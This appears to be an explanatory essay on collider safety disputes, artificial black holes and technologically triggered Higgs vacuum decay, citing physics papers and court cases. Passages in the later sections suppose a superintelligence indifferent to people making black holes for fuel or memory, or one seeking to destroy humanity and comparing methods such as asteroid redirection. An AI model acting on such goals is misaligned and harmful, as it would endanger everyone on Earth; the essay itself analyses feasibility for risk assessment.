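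In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned the idea in the letters page of *Scientific American*, in connection with RHIC. He called a disaster "not plausible", but a surge of press inquiries followed, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director appointed a committee to investigate, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), by the physicist Joseph Kapusta. Robert Jaffe, Wilczek and two colleagues published the committee's findings as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded every scenario.

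A small strangelet is much less stable than a large one because a greater share of its quarks lie at the surface. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that in a strangelet with as much matter as 20 protons or neutrons, this raises the energy by about 50 MeV per proton or neutron, far more than the few MeV each that typically hold a nucleus together.

A strangelet would probably also repel nuclei, because both would be positively charged. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three would cancel out. But strange quarks are heavier, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Only a negative strangelet would attract nuclei, and theorists consider a stable one extremely unlikely, though they have no rigorous proof.

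Heat also makes strangelets unlikely to form in colliders. A strangelet would break apart at some tens of billions of degrees, and collisions at RHIC reach about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. Higher-energy collisions also leave fewer surplus quarks per unit of volume from which a strangelet could form. For both reasons, the LHC is less likely to make strangelets than RHIC, and RHIC is less likely to than the lower-energy machines of the 1980s and 1990s. Experimenters searched for strangelets at two of those older machines, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, and found none.

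Jaffe and colleagues also used evidence from the Moon that did not depend on a theory of quark matter. Many cosmic rays are iron nuclei. On Earth they hit the light nuclei of the air, but the Moon has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its surface. The Moon has therefore survived billions of years of collisions between heavy nuclei at energies that match or exceed those at RHIC, where the reviewers expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

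This argument needs two assumptions. The first is that iron nuclei are similar enough to gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy. The second is that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would survive long enough to start converting matter, though it would hit the lunar soil very fast and might break up first. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the same simple model, which treats the collision as a hot furnace, described the particles from both copper and gold. The speeds of those particles also supported what the reviewers had assumed.

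In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz offered a way round the problem of speed. Cosmic rays sometimes hit one another in the space between the stars, and any strangelets they made there would eventually collect in newly forming stars. The strangelets would then make those stars explode, and astronomers have not seen such explosions. This argument works only if the strangelets survive long enough to end up in a star. It would not work for neutral black holes, which Giddings and Mangano expect to fly straight out of the galaxy.

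Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, showed that both bounds could fail for strangelets with sufficiently unfavourable properties, though he did not refute the theoretical arguments for safety. The astronomical evidence for safety is therefore weaker for strangelets than for black holes, but RHIC's own results have strengthened the theoretical case.

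### Critics and courts

The most detailed scientific challenge to the LHC's safety case, Plaga's *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), came out just before the collider started. In his model, a black hole survives long enough to take in matter as fast as the pressure of its own radiation allows (the Eddington limit), and turns that matter into enough Hawking radiation to harm CERN's surroundings or the whole Earth. Plaga argued that such holes would leave no trace in existing observations of stars, and he proposed precautions for running the collider. He said that Giddings and Mangano had started from different assumptions about the holes, and did not claim that they had made a technical error.

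Giddings and Mangano had already considered an Eddington limit in their own paper, but doubted that it would apply because matter falling evenly into a hole radiates inefficiently. They added that many holes radiating at that limit would conflict with the observed cooling of white dwarfs. They answered Plaga in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). The law professor Eric Johnson, who has followed the controversy for years, writes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that they responded to some of Plaga's arguments but not all.

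Johnson complains more broadly that the reasons for confidence kept changing. He considers the assurances physicists gave in 1999 substantially mistaken. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate, and work by the physicist William Unruh raised doubts about how universal Hawking radiation is. The 2008 papers added an argument based on white dwarfs and neutron stars. This history is a good reason not to trust any single argument completely, but the later arguments did not all replace the earlier ones. Ellis and colleagues still rely first on evaporation, and they need the argument about stars only if black holes don't evaporate.

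Courts in the United States and Germany rejected challenges to the LHC without deciding whether it was safe. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho tried to stop the collider through a federal court in Hawaii in 2008. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they had invoked. In Germany, a woman wanted her government to act against the experiments through its membership of CERN. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in 2010. It held that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough, and that she had to explain how the damage could come about even if the threat was to the whole Earth.

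Johnson asks in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a judge should do if such a case does reach that question. The judge cannot check a long paper on gravity in higher dimensions, and many of the people who can check it work for the laboratory or hope to use its results. Johnson writes that all five members of the panel that wrote CERN's 2008 report came from the laboratory's Theory Division. That is slightly wrong, because the title page places Igor Tkachev at an institute in Moscow, but the other four did work at CERN. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written a paper that the panel relied on heavily for its verdict on stable black holes.

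According to Johnson, CERN also handled one critic poorly. The German scientist Otto Rössler wrote papers warning about the LHC, and two major journals rejected them. CERN's scientists never formally answered him, and the laboratory posted comments about his work on a website covering its environmental record instead of on its safety pages.

None of this makes the physics wrong. The calculations are public, and the survival of old white dwarfs is evidence that does not depend on CERN. But a panel drawn mostly from the laboratory is poorly placed to reassure a judge who has to take the calculations on trust. CERN could easily have reduced the problem by asking physicists with no connection to the LHC to look for mistakes and publish their findings.

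## Could a superintelligence make a black hole on purpose?

Both sides of the collider dispute treated a black hole as a possible accident. Someone who wanted one could choose its mass and design a machine to make it, and a superintelligence might have far more energy than any laboratory.

The best-known proposal comes from the mathematician Louis Crane and Shawn Westmoreland. In *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?* (2009), they looked for a black hole that would be light enough to push, radiate enough power to serve as an engine, and last long enough to be useful. One candidate has a mass of 606,000 tonnes, slightly less than that of the largest oil tanker ever built when fully loaded.

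A hole of that mass contains about 5 × 10²⁵ joules, by E = mc². The world now uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so making the hole would take about 90,000 years of human energy use, or all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten years. The Sun emits as much in a seventh of a second. A square of perfect solar panels 400 kilometres on a side, placed a million kilometres above the Sun's surface, could collect that energy in a year if the panels could survive there. The energy is therefore out of reach for an actor confined to the Earth, but might not be for one that had spread through the solar system.

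Greater intelligence can't much reduce the energy needed to make this black hole. Energy is conserved, so all the energy in the hole has to be supplied from somewhere, and it has to fit inside a radius of 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, about a thousandth of the radius of a proton.

### Squeezing matter

Matter already holds a lot of energy as mass, so compressing 606,000 tonnes of rock might seem easier than gathering 5 × 10²⁵ joules. Shainline (2019), in *Does Cosmological Evolution Select for Technology?*, suggests that a future civilisation might compress matter with high-power lasers or magnetic fields, the two methods fusion researchers use now, though he calls the practical means speculative.

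The difficulty is that 606,000 tonnes of matter would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times as dense as an atomic nucleus to become a black hole. Protons, neutrons and electrons all obey the exclusion principle, which prevents two identical particles from occupying the same state. If a machine squeezes them into a smaller space, they have to move faster, and this takes work. Gravity does that work in a collapsing star, but here the machine would have to do it.

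Compressing matter to such densities takes vastly more energy than the matter's own mass contains. The added energy also has gravity, so a hole would form from much less than 606,000 tonnes of matter. A rough calculation that treats the particles as a simple gas gives about ten grams. Nearly all of the hole's mass would come from the energy used in compression, so starting with matter saves almost no energy. By the end, each proton or neutron would have about ten million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider.

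### Colliding particles

The smallest possible black hole would take far less energy to make. Two particles that collide at the Planck energy might form one with a mass of about 22 micrograms. It would contain about two billion joules, the energy in a tank of petrol, but getting that much energy into two particles would be hard.

The astronomer Avi Loeb estimates in Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* that a straight accelerator using existing technology would have to be 10,000 light-years long. *Destroying the universe*, an essay from 2026, gives a length somewhat smaller than the radius of the Milky Way. The length depends on the assumed strength of the electric field, since a stronger field supplies the same energy over a shorter distance. Loeb thinks that accelerators in which a laser drives waves through plasma might be 10,000 times shorter, or about a light-year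 long, which is the size of the cloud of comets around the solar system.

An accelerator can be shortened only so far. Above about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, the Schwinger limit, an electric field rapidly turns its own energy into pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antimatter counterpart). An accelerator operating at this limit would have to be about 9 million kilometres long, roughly 25 times the distance to the Moon. *Destroying the universe* mentions this possibility but expresses doubt that any realistic method could come close.

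The particles also have to hit each other. At the Planck energy, the target area is only about 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. With beams as intense as any now planned, about 10³⁵ particle encounters per square centimetre per second, two particles would collide about once every 10²³ years. Denser beams would make collisions more frequent, as would higher energies, which enlarge the target but need a longer accelerator. *Destroying the universe* concludes that these collisions seem to need engineering on the scale of a galaxy. It is also unclear whether a collision right at the Planck energy would make a proper black hole, because nobody has a tested theory of gravity at that energy.

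Making a black hole could be easier if nature has large extra dimensions, which the LHC has been looking for, or many undiscovered particle species. Dvali and Osmanov (2023) explain in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* that if nature has N particle species, gravity becomes strong at an energy √N times lower than the Planck energy. The roughly 100 known species lower this energy by a factor of ten. Nature would need about 10³⁰ species to bring it within the LHC's range.

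A builder could also use more than two particles. Physicists call high-energy particles "hard" and low-energy ones "soft", and a black hole could in principle form from a few hard particles or from a great many soft ones. For particles that obey the exclusion principle, the energy each one needs falls only as the cube root of their number:

energy per particle ≈ Planck energy / N^(1/3)

Using eight times as many particles therefore halves the energy each one needs but quadruples the total. A builder using particles no more energetic than the LHC's would need about 5 × 10⁴⁵ of them, with a combined energy equivalent to the mass of the Moon, all arriving together in a space about a tenth of a millimetre across. *Destroying the universe* considers an implosion of many particles and finds the necessary precision very implausible. Dvali and Osmanov also expect that manufacturing black holes would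 need high-energy collisions.

The essay nonetheless gives a 30 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could make the tiny black holes that matter for vacuum decay. This is a personal guess about civilisations that may command whole galaxies. The essay rates deliberate vacuum decay by any route as very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system.

### Focusing light

Photons, the particles of light, don't obey the exclusion principle, so any number of them can share the same state. In general relativity all energy has gravity, so enough light in a small enough space should collapse into a black hole. Physicists call the result a kugelblitz, German for "ball lightning". Crane and Westmoreland proposed to make their hole this way, with a gamma-ray laser firing inwards from all sides. Shainline cites an earlier estimate by Crane that a laser the size of a small asteroid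 would be enough.

*No black holes from light* (Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, 2024) points out that proposals to make a black hole by concentrating light left out quantum effects. Long before the light was concentrated enough to collapse, its electric field would pass the Schwinger limit and produce electrons and positrons. These would fly out of the region at nearly the speed of light, taking energy with them.

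They modelled this as a balance between energy flowing into a sphere of radius R and energy leaking out:

rate of change = 4πR²f − D

Here f is the intensity of the incoming light and D is the rate of loss. The energy stored in the sphere grows with the square of the field strength, but the loss grows with the cube. The loss therefore comes to equal the supply, and the field settles at a fixed strength. A black hole can form only if that strength is more than about 10²⁷ volts divided by R. For Crane and Westmoreland's hole this is roughly 10⁴⁵ volts per metre, whereas the strongest field made in a laboratory is about 10¹⁵.

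The light would need an intensity of about 10⁸³ watts per square metre to overcome the losses over a region one metre in radius. The best lasers reach 10²⁷. Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues conclude that light can't form a black hole with a radius between 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁸ metres, a range that includes every hole an actor in the solar system could hope to make.

The model is simple, but most of its simplifications make the black hole seem easier to create. It counts only one kind of loss and treats the field as uniform, although focused beams produce pairs more efficiently than a uniform field does. A builder could suppress the pairs by making the field vary over extremely short distances, about 10⁻²² of the hole's radius. For Crane and Westmoreland's hole, that is shorter than the Planck length, below which distance may not make sense. Trapping the particles in a container wouldn't help much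 either, because they would radiate away most of their energy as they stopped.

A sudden pulse is harder to rule out, because the calculation assumes that the light flows in for much longer than it takes to cross the region. A pulse short enough to break that assumption would need a power of at least about 10⁵¹ watts, ten billion times the output of the brightest quasars, which are the most luminous steady objects known. But the pulse would last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds and contain no more energy than the hole itself, whereas a quasar shines for millions of years. Nothing known comes near the required power, though this doesn't quite prove that no pulse could work. The laser light would also have to hit a target far smaller than a proton from every side within those 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

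Loeb disputed the result, arguing that it ignored gravity and that light could form black holes in the early universe or in very large, thin concentrations. In *Reply to Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"* (2024), the same four physicists answered that they had considered gravity and found it much weaker than the losses. They added that both of his examples lie outside the conditions they claimed to cover. Their reply seems right. The smallest black hole above their range would have more than 30,000 times the Sun's mass. *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025) repeats the conclusion.

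### Would it swallow the Earth?

Suppose someone overcomes these obstacles and makes Crane and Westmoreland's black hole. Its temperature would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ kelvin. If it emitted only light, its power would be about one petawatt (10¹⁵ watts) and it would last nearly 600 years. Crane and Westmoreland include the other particles it would emit and get a power of 160 petawatts and a lifetime of about 3.5 years.

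Their two figures are consistent. At a steady 160 petawatts, 5 × 10²⁵ joules would last about 11 years, but the power rises as the hole shrinks, which cuts the lifetime to a third of that.

The hole would emit close to the power of all the sunlight falling on the Earth, from a single point. That equals 38 megatons of TNT every second, or two and a half Castle Bravo tests. At this rate the hole would lose about 1.8 kilograms per second.

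To see whether it could grow, compare that loss with the fastest rate at which it could take in matter. If the surrounding material flows in freely like a fluid, the rate is roughly

growth = 4πG²M²ρ/v³

where ρ is the density of the material and v is the speed of sound in it. At the centre of the Earth ρ is about 13,000 kilograms per cubic metre and v about 11 kilometres per second. The hole would gain about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms per second, nearly ten billion times less than it loses. So it could not swallow the Earth. It would shrink as if it were in empty space.

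The hole could still do terrible damage. Nothing solid could hold up an object so small and heavy. If released at the surface, it would fall through the ground and swing back and forth through the planet, taking about 40 minutes for each crossing. It would release the equivalent of several kilotons of TNT in every metre of its path, though neutrinos would carry part of that away harmlessly. In its last second, it would release about 27 million megatons. Over its lifetime, it would release 13 billion megatons, which is more than a hundred times the usual estimates for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs and enough to warm all the oceans by nearly ten degrees.

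How much of this reached living things would depend on where the hole was, since heat released deep in the Earth takes a very long time to reach the surface. A hole kept as far away as the Moon would be fairly harmless until its final burst, because its radiation would be more than ten thousand times weaker than sunlight by the time it reached the Earth.

A heavier hole gains mass faster and loses it more slowly. The two rates are equal at a little over 100 million tonnes, about 200 times the mass of Crane and Westmoreland's hole. The real threshold is probably higher, because a hole near this mass would heat the surrounding matter and push it away. Even above the threshold, growth starts very slowly:

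| Mass of the hole | Energy it contains | What it would do inside the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 22 micrograms | 2 × 10⁹ J (half a tonne of TNT) | vanish at once |
| 1 kilogram | 9 × 10¹⁶ J (21 megatons) | explode at once |
| 606,000 tonnes | 5 × 10²⁵ J | radiate for 3.5 years, then explode |
| 200 million tonnes | 2 × 10²⁸ J | consume the planet in about 300 million years |
| 60 trillion tonnes | 5 × 10³³ J | consume the planet in about 1,000 years |

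The times in the last two rows are the shortest plausible ones because they assume that heat from infalling matter never slows the matter behind it. A black hole that could swallow the Earth within a thousand years would have the mass of an asteroid 35 kilometres across, and the energy equivalent of that mass is more than the Sun emits in five months.

### Why an agent might want one

The motive Crane now takes most seriously is energy. In a reply to Vidal, he called black holes for energy production "a practical suggestion for the middle-term future". A black hole converts everything that falls into it into radiation, whereas nuclear fusion releases less than one per cent of the energy in its fuel's mass.

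But a black hole must be fed matter to give back more energy than went into making it. Keeping Crane and Westmoreland's hole at a constant mass would require pushing 1.8 kilograms of matter per second into a target smaller than a proton, against radiation roughly as powerful as all the sunlight reaching Earth. If nobody can feed it, the hole returns only the 5 × 10²⁵ joules used to make it, over 3.5 years, and its owner cannot delay the release until the energy is needed.

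A black hole used as a battery might be good enough for a spacecraft. If a mirror could send all of the hole's radiation backwards, the thrust would accelerate the hole by about 0.9 metres per second every second, and after a year it would be moving at nearly a tenth of the speed of light. The ship's mass would reduce the acceleration, and nobody knows how to make a mirror that reflects such energetic gamma rays.

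Dvali and Osmanov argue that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will eventually use black holes as computers. A photon confined to a box of radius R has an energy of at least about ħc/R, where ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects, so storing a lot of information in a small box this way takes a lot of energy. They say a black hole can store information using far less energy per unit, and that nothing else of the same size can hold more. They calculate that a black hole of about a kilogram, roughly the mass of a human brain, would have a million times the brain's memory.

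The drawback is that units of memory that need less energy take longer to read, so Dvali and Osmanov expect a civilisation to prefer many microscopic holes to a few large ones. These small holes would be hot and bright, and the two suggest looking for their neutrinos with IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice.

Their argument assumes a need for compact memory that nobody has yet. By their figures, ten billion quantum bits in a device a centimetre across need less energy than the mass of one electron contains. Black holes would be worth using only if a machine needed vastly more memory. The machine would also have to cope with the explosions, since a one-kilogram black hole releases 21 megatons of energy in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

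Crane's other motive is to create new universes. This builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that each black hole gives rise to a new universe with slightly different physical constants, so that universes which make many black holes become common. Shainline adds that technology could make far more black holes than stars do. He estimates that the Milky Way has had about a billion supernovae of the kind that leave black holes, and that one ordinary asteroid could supply the material for a trillion artificial ones. He cites an estimate that about 10 kilograms is the smallest mass likely to grow into a new universe.

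The new universe would have no further contact with the old one, so its makers would have to value its existence for its own sake. On their side, they would see a 10-kilogram black hole explode with the force of about 215 megatons, more than four times that of the largest bomb ever tested. A superintelligence that wanted many universes and did not care about people could therefore be dangerous, though it would have little reason to work near the Earth when the asteroids offer plenty of material.

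Someone might also build a black hole as a threat. The threat would work only if the victims believed that the hole existed and that its owner would release it, and it would last only a few years because the hole would evaporate.

### Computers that collapse

A computer could also become a black hole by growing too large or too dense. The physicist Dan Roberts, writing for Sequoia Capital, imagines an AI that keeps adding graphics processors (GPUs), the chips it runs on. If someone stacks N identical servers together, their total mass and the corresponding Schwarzschild radius grow in proportion to N, but the radius of the stack grows only as the cube root of N. With enough servers, the Schwarzschild radius exceeds the stack's radius, and the stack becomes a black hole.

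Roberts puts that point at about 10³⁷ GPUs, assuming that a server holding eight of them weighs 130 kilograms. By the same arithmetic, the stack would have the mass of about 150 million Suns and extend nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would collapse much sooner, at just under 10³⁰ GPUs, because no known cold matter can support more than about three times the Sun's mass against its own gravity. Turning the entire Earth into servers would supply about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, and spreading the servers out in orbit would prevent the collapse.

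Roberts aims to show that unlimited computation is impossible, and he says he doesn't expect an AI to trap itself in a black hole. The limit is far too distant to be a danger, but it also offers little comfort, because an AI could do a great deal of harm with far fewer than 10²³ GPUs.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram computer could be. A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Squeezing the computer doesn't raise that number, but it shortens the time signals take to cross the machine, so the parts can work together more closely. The most compact computer possible would be a black hole. No one could compress a one-kilogram computer that far by accident, because it would have to shrink to about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

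### Cheaper ways to do harm

An actor who could gather 5 × 10²⁵ joules and aim them at a point smaller than a proton could do terrible damage without making a black hole, by pointing the laser at the Earth. Redirecting an asteroid would take far less energy. Changing the speed of a ten-kilometre asteroid by one metre per second takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, a hundred billion times less than the black hole contains, and a small change made early enough can turn a near miss into a hit. If the aim were only to kill people, releasing a disease would take even less energy.

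Destroying the Earth is the only task for which a black hole seems specially suited, because a growing hole would consume the planet without further help. Even so, using a black hole would take more energy than blowing the Earth up, unless the actor could wait tens of thousands of years or more. Blowing the Earth apart, so that its pieces never fall back together, would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, and any hole that could swallow the planet in less than about 20,000 years contains more energy than that.

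The comparison would change if the actor did not have to make the black hole. Some physicists think small black holes may have formed in the early universe, and an actor who found one of the right mass might try to steer it into the Earth. As *Destroying the universe* notes, nobody has confirmed seeing the bursts that the smallest of them should give off as they evaporate. Moving a black hole as heavy as an asteroid would also be difficult.

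A superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would therefore seem to have little reason to choose a black hole. An indifferent one might unintentionally endanger people by making black holes for fuel or memory, but it would first have to solve problems that may have no solution. But these comparisons all rest on the assumption that a black hole can do no more damage than its own energy and gravity allow. That assumption would be badly wrong if a 22-microgram hole, which has only the energy of a tank of petrol, could set off vacuum decay.

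## Vacuum decay set off by technology

Physicists call a state of empty space a false vacuum if it is stable against small disturbances but is not the state of lowest energy. Vacuum decay is the change of a false vacuum into a lower-energy state, and it spreads outward at nearly the speed of light. If empty space is a false vacuum and a small trigger could make it decay, an actor would not need the energy output of a star to destroy the Earth. The vacuum would supply the energy, just as wood does when a match starts a forest fire.

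"Empty" here means free of particles. Fields, such as the electromagnetic field, extend through all of space, and particles are small disturbances in them. The values of the fields in the vacuum determine which particles can exist, how heavy they are and how they interact. A different vacuum would have no ordinary chemistry, so nothing living would survive the change.

### Why small bubbles collapse and large ones grow

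The decay would begin in a tiny bubble of the new vacuum. The bubble's wall costs energy, while the change inside it releases energy. For a bubble of radius R, the total is

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy in each unit of the wall's area and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases. Doubling the radius multiplies the cost by four and the gain by eight. If σ and ε are both 1, E is 8.4 at a radius of 1, 16.8 at 2, zero at 3 and −67 at 4.

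The bubble's energy peaks at a radius of R = 2σ/ε. Smaller bubbles collapse and larger ones keep growing, because in each case the change lowers the bubble's energy. *Destroying the universe* compares this to a fizzy drink, in which the smallest gas bubbles redissolve. The drink's bubbles tend to form on the side of the bottle, because its surface supplies part of their boundary.

Someone could make a bubble grow by supplying the peak energy, 16πσ³/3ε². A bubble could also appear by tunnelling, a quantum process that lets a system cross an energy barrier without enough energy to climb it. A bubble of radius 3σ/ε has zero total energy, so it could appear without violating the conservation of energy. In 1977 the physicist Sidney Coleman calculated that such bubbles appear at a rate proportional to e^(−B), where B = 27π²σ⁴/2ε³ in units where the speed of light and ħ equal one. Because the rate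 depends exponentially on B, moderate changes in σ or ε can make the difference between a vacuum that decays at once and one that lasts almost forever.

The energy released by a growing bubble goes into accelerating its wall. In Coleman's solution, the wall never trails a flash of light from the bubble's original edge by more than the bubble's original radius. That radius would be far smaller than an atom, so nobody would get a useful warning.

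In 1980 Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation. They found that gravity can prevent some false vacua from decaying, but that if decay does occur, the space inside the bubble would probably collapse. They called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe", because the new vacuum would have different constants of nature, which would rule out life and chemistry as we know them. The collapse would also leave no chance for another kind of life to develop inside. The bubble's wall would keep expanding, so the collapse would not save anyone outside.

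### Is our vacuum false?

The best-known reason to suspect that our vacuum is false comes from the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. When the field has a large value h, it stores roughly λh⁴/4 of energy per unit volume. The number λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself and changes with the energy scale. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers λ at high energies. If λ becomes negative, the stored energy first rises with h and then falls, so a lower-energy state lies beyond a barrier.

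The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, seems to predict that our vacuum is false, or metastable. Recent papers, such as *Thermal false vacuum decay near black holes is aspherical* (2026), treat it as well known that the Standard Model's vacuum is metastable. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, puts the top of the barrier between this vacuum and a lower-energy one at a field value of about 10¹⁰ GeV, more than 700,000 times the energy of a collision in the LHC.

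The prediction is uncertain for two reasons. First, the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark put the universe close to the boundary between a stable and a false vacuum. The top quark's mass is the main source of uncertainty, and a slightly lower value would make the vacuum stable. *Destroying the universe* gives a 90 per cent chance that the true values imply a false vacuum, and predicts better measurements no earlier than the early 2030s. Second, nobody has tested the Standard Model anywhere near 10¹⁰ GeV. Undiscovered particles could change λ at energies below that, and no planned collider will reach 10¹⁰ GeV.

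Even if the vacuum is false, it should last far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018 that its expected lifetime is about 10¹³⁹ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 10⁵⁸ years. Spontaneous decay is therefore not a practical concern, but these estimates don't account for deliberate attempts to cause it.

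### A trigger of about 500 joules

Strumia calculated the smallest disturbance of the Higgs field that would grow by itself. It contains about a thousand Higgs bosons in a region roughly 10⁻²⁵ metres across, and about 500 joules of energy, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. That much energy is easy to supply, but the bosons are difficult to arrange because they have to overlap and act together as one smooth wave.

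Two colliding particles almost never produce such a wave, even if they have enough energy. Strumia finds that the chance is about e^(−1000), or 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is comparable to that of spontaneous tunnelling, so repeating the collision doesn't make a wave likely.

Some physicists have proposed a way round this, called Higgsplosion. The number of ways to produce N Higgs bosons grows as N factorial, and a simple calculation suggests that this growth could overcome the suppression when N is about a thousand. But the calculation relies on an approximation that breaks down at around the same N. Strumia reviews calculations that avoid the approximation, in which the suppression remains.

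Strumia also considers whether the colliding particles' energy could help the field over the barrier. In models where the bubble's wall is thin compared with its radius, that energy can reduce the exponent to about 16 per cent of its original size. The Higgs field doesn't form thin walls, and he argues that the reduction in its case is negligible. This part of his argument is less secure because it relies on simplified shapes for the field, which he admits can't capture the full problem.

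Natural cosmic-ray collisions provide a partial check on this risk. In a 1983 *Nature* paper on the stability of our vacuum, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to argue that accelerators are safe. The argument is simpler here than it is for black holes, because it doesn't matter whether the collision products stop inside a planet. A bubble that started anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, would already have arrived. The usual estimate is that the most energetic collision between two cosmic rays in that region reached about 10¹¹ GeV, millions of times the energy of the LHC.

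Strumia thinks the usual estimate of the number of such collisions may be far too low, since cosmic rays are probably crowded together where they originate. If they come from magnetars, which are neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields, there could have been up to 10⁵⁹ times as many collisions. Even on his most generous assumptions, the total is below about 10⁶⁹, far too few to make an outcome with odds of one in 10⁴³⁴ likely. A few collisions among three cosmic rays may have happened at these energies, but none among a thousand. The survival of the universe is therefore good evidence that two-particle collisions are safe, but almost no evidence about the safety of a machine that brings many particles together in a controlled way.

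Simply heating a small region wouldn't work either. Heat supplies energy for crossing the barrier, but hot particles also interact with the Higgs field and raise the energy needed to reach large field values, so decay stays exponentially suppressed at every temperature. A dense lump of matter would also raise the energy needed, because most particles would become heavier if the field rose.

### Machines that might assemble the wave

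In a 2026 revision of his paper, Strumia describes a machine that might avoid the suppression. Four or more beams of electrons would meet in a region about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres in radius. The electrons would all spin in the same direction relative to their motion, so they would produce only one of the forces that act on the Higgs field. That force would create pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles from the vacuum, trap the particles and expel the antiparticles. Each trapped particle would make it more likely that others join it in the same state, much as light builds up in a laser. The wave would grow step by step instead of having to appear all at once, which is very unlikely.

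In Strumia's computer simulation of this, a source with a strength of 90 on his scale made the Higgs field grow and then level off. At 100, the source produced a bubble that expanded at the speed of light. Producing the bubble took about 20 million electrons within roughly 10⁻³⁰ seconds, with a total energy of about 160 million joules, or the energy in five litres of petrol.

Each electron would need about seven million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. An accelerator operating at 100 million volts per metre, about the most that conventional designs aim for, would have to be about 500 million kilometres long, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The electrons would also have to arrive almost as densely packed as the exclusion principle allows. Strumia estimates that present colliders fall short of a similar limit by a factor of about 10^15.

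He doesn't claim that the machine would work, and he calls for a full computation, because he chose favourable conditions, left out several effects and found that small numerical factors decide the outcome. He also acknowledges help from the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT with the update. The result still matters because an accelerator of that length would fit inside the solar system. If a full computation confirms it, the main protection would be the difficulty of focusing the beams, rather than their energy or the machine's size.

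The other scheme in the paper is to make the Higgs bosons first and then send them all to one point. In one of Strumia's simulations of this, an incoming wave pushed the field far past the top of the barrier, but the bubble was slightly too weak and dissolved. A slightly stronger wave started the decay.

The bosons would come from collisions between muons and antimuons. A Higgs boson with an energy of 10⁹ GeV would travel only about 0.4 micrometres before it decayed, so the collisions would have to happen very close to the target. Even with perfect beams, only about one muon encounter in a hundred million would produce a Higgs boson, so making a thousand bosons would take about 10¹¹ encounters. *Destroying the universe* adds that the trigger needs a wave that closes in from all sides at once, but ordinary collisions make bosons that each travel in one direction. The debris from failed collisions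 would probably ruin the wave too.

### Tiny black holes as seeds

A black hole might help a bubble of new vacuum form, much as the side of a bottle helps gas bubbles form. Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, trace the idea to the 1980s. In 2014 Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and Benjamin Withers concluded that black holes of up to about a billion Planck masses, or very roughly ten kilograms, might destabilise the vacuum before they evaporated. Burda, Gregory and Moss applied the idea to the Higgs field in 2015. In their calculation, the bubble forms around the hole and leaves a slightly smaller hole inside. The exponent that suppresses the decay is proportional to the area the horizon loses, so the suppression can be weak if the hole is small.

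If they are right, the builder doesn't have to make a hole of any particular size. Every evaporating black hole passes through the dangerous range as it shrinks, so Crane and Westmoreland's 606,000-tonne hole would trigger vacuum decay in its last moments and destroy far more than the Earth. This would also mean that no black hole has finished evaporating in our past light cone. Some physicists have used this to set limits on how many small black holes could have formed in the early universe. Detecting the final burst of even one would show that black holes don't trigger decay, but nobody has yet done so.

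The main objection is that the calculation by Burda, Gregory and Moss treats the hole as if it were in balance with surroundings at its own temperature, whereas a real small hole sits in cold space and only sends radiation outwards. Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov redid the calculation for this situation in simplified models in 2021 and found that the decay stays exponentially suppressed. Strumia reached the same conclusion for the Higgs field in the 2022 paper *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay*. The dispute continued, and Gregory reviewed the case for seeding again in 2024.

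Geller and Telem offer a physical explanation for the suppression. A black hole can emit a bubble wall in the same way as it emits particles, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/T) for a wall of energy E and a hole of temperature T. Smaller holes are hotter, so a small enough hole should throw out walls with plenty of energy to cross the barrier. But a fast-moving wall gives off radiation and slows down almost at once. The energy it can keep is at most about

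E_max ≈ 4πσr³/δ

where r is the hole's Schwarzschild radius and δ is the thickness of the wall. Halving the radius doubles the temperature but cuts this limit to an eighth. In their simulations, giving the wall a harder initial push beyond a certain point did not make it travel any farther.

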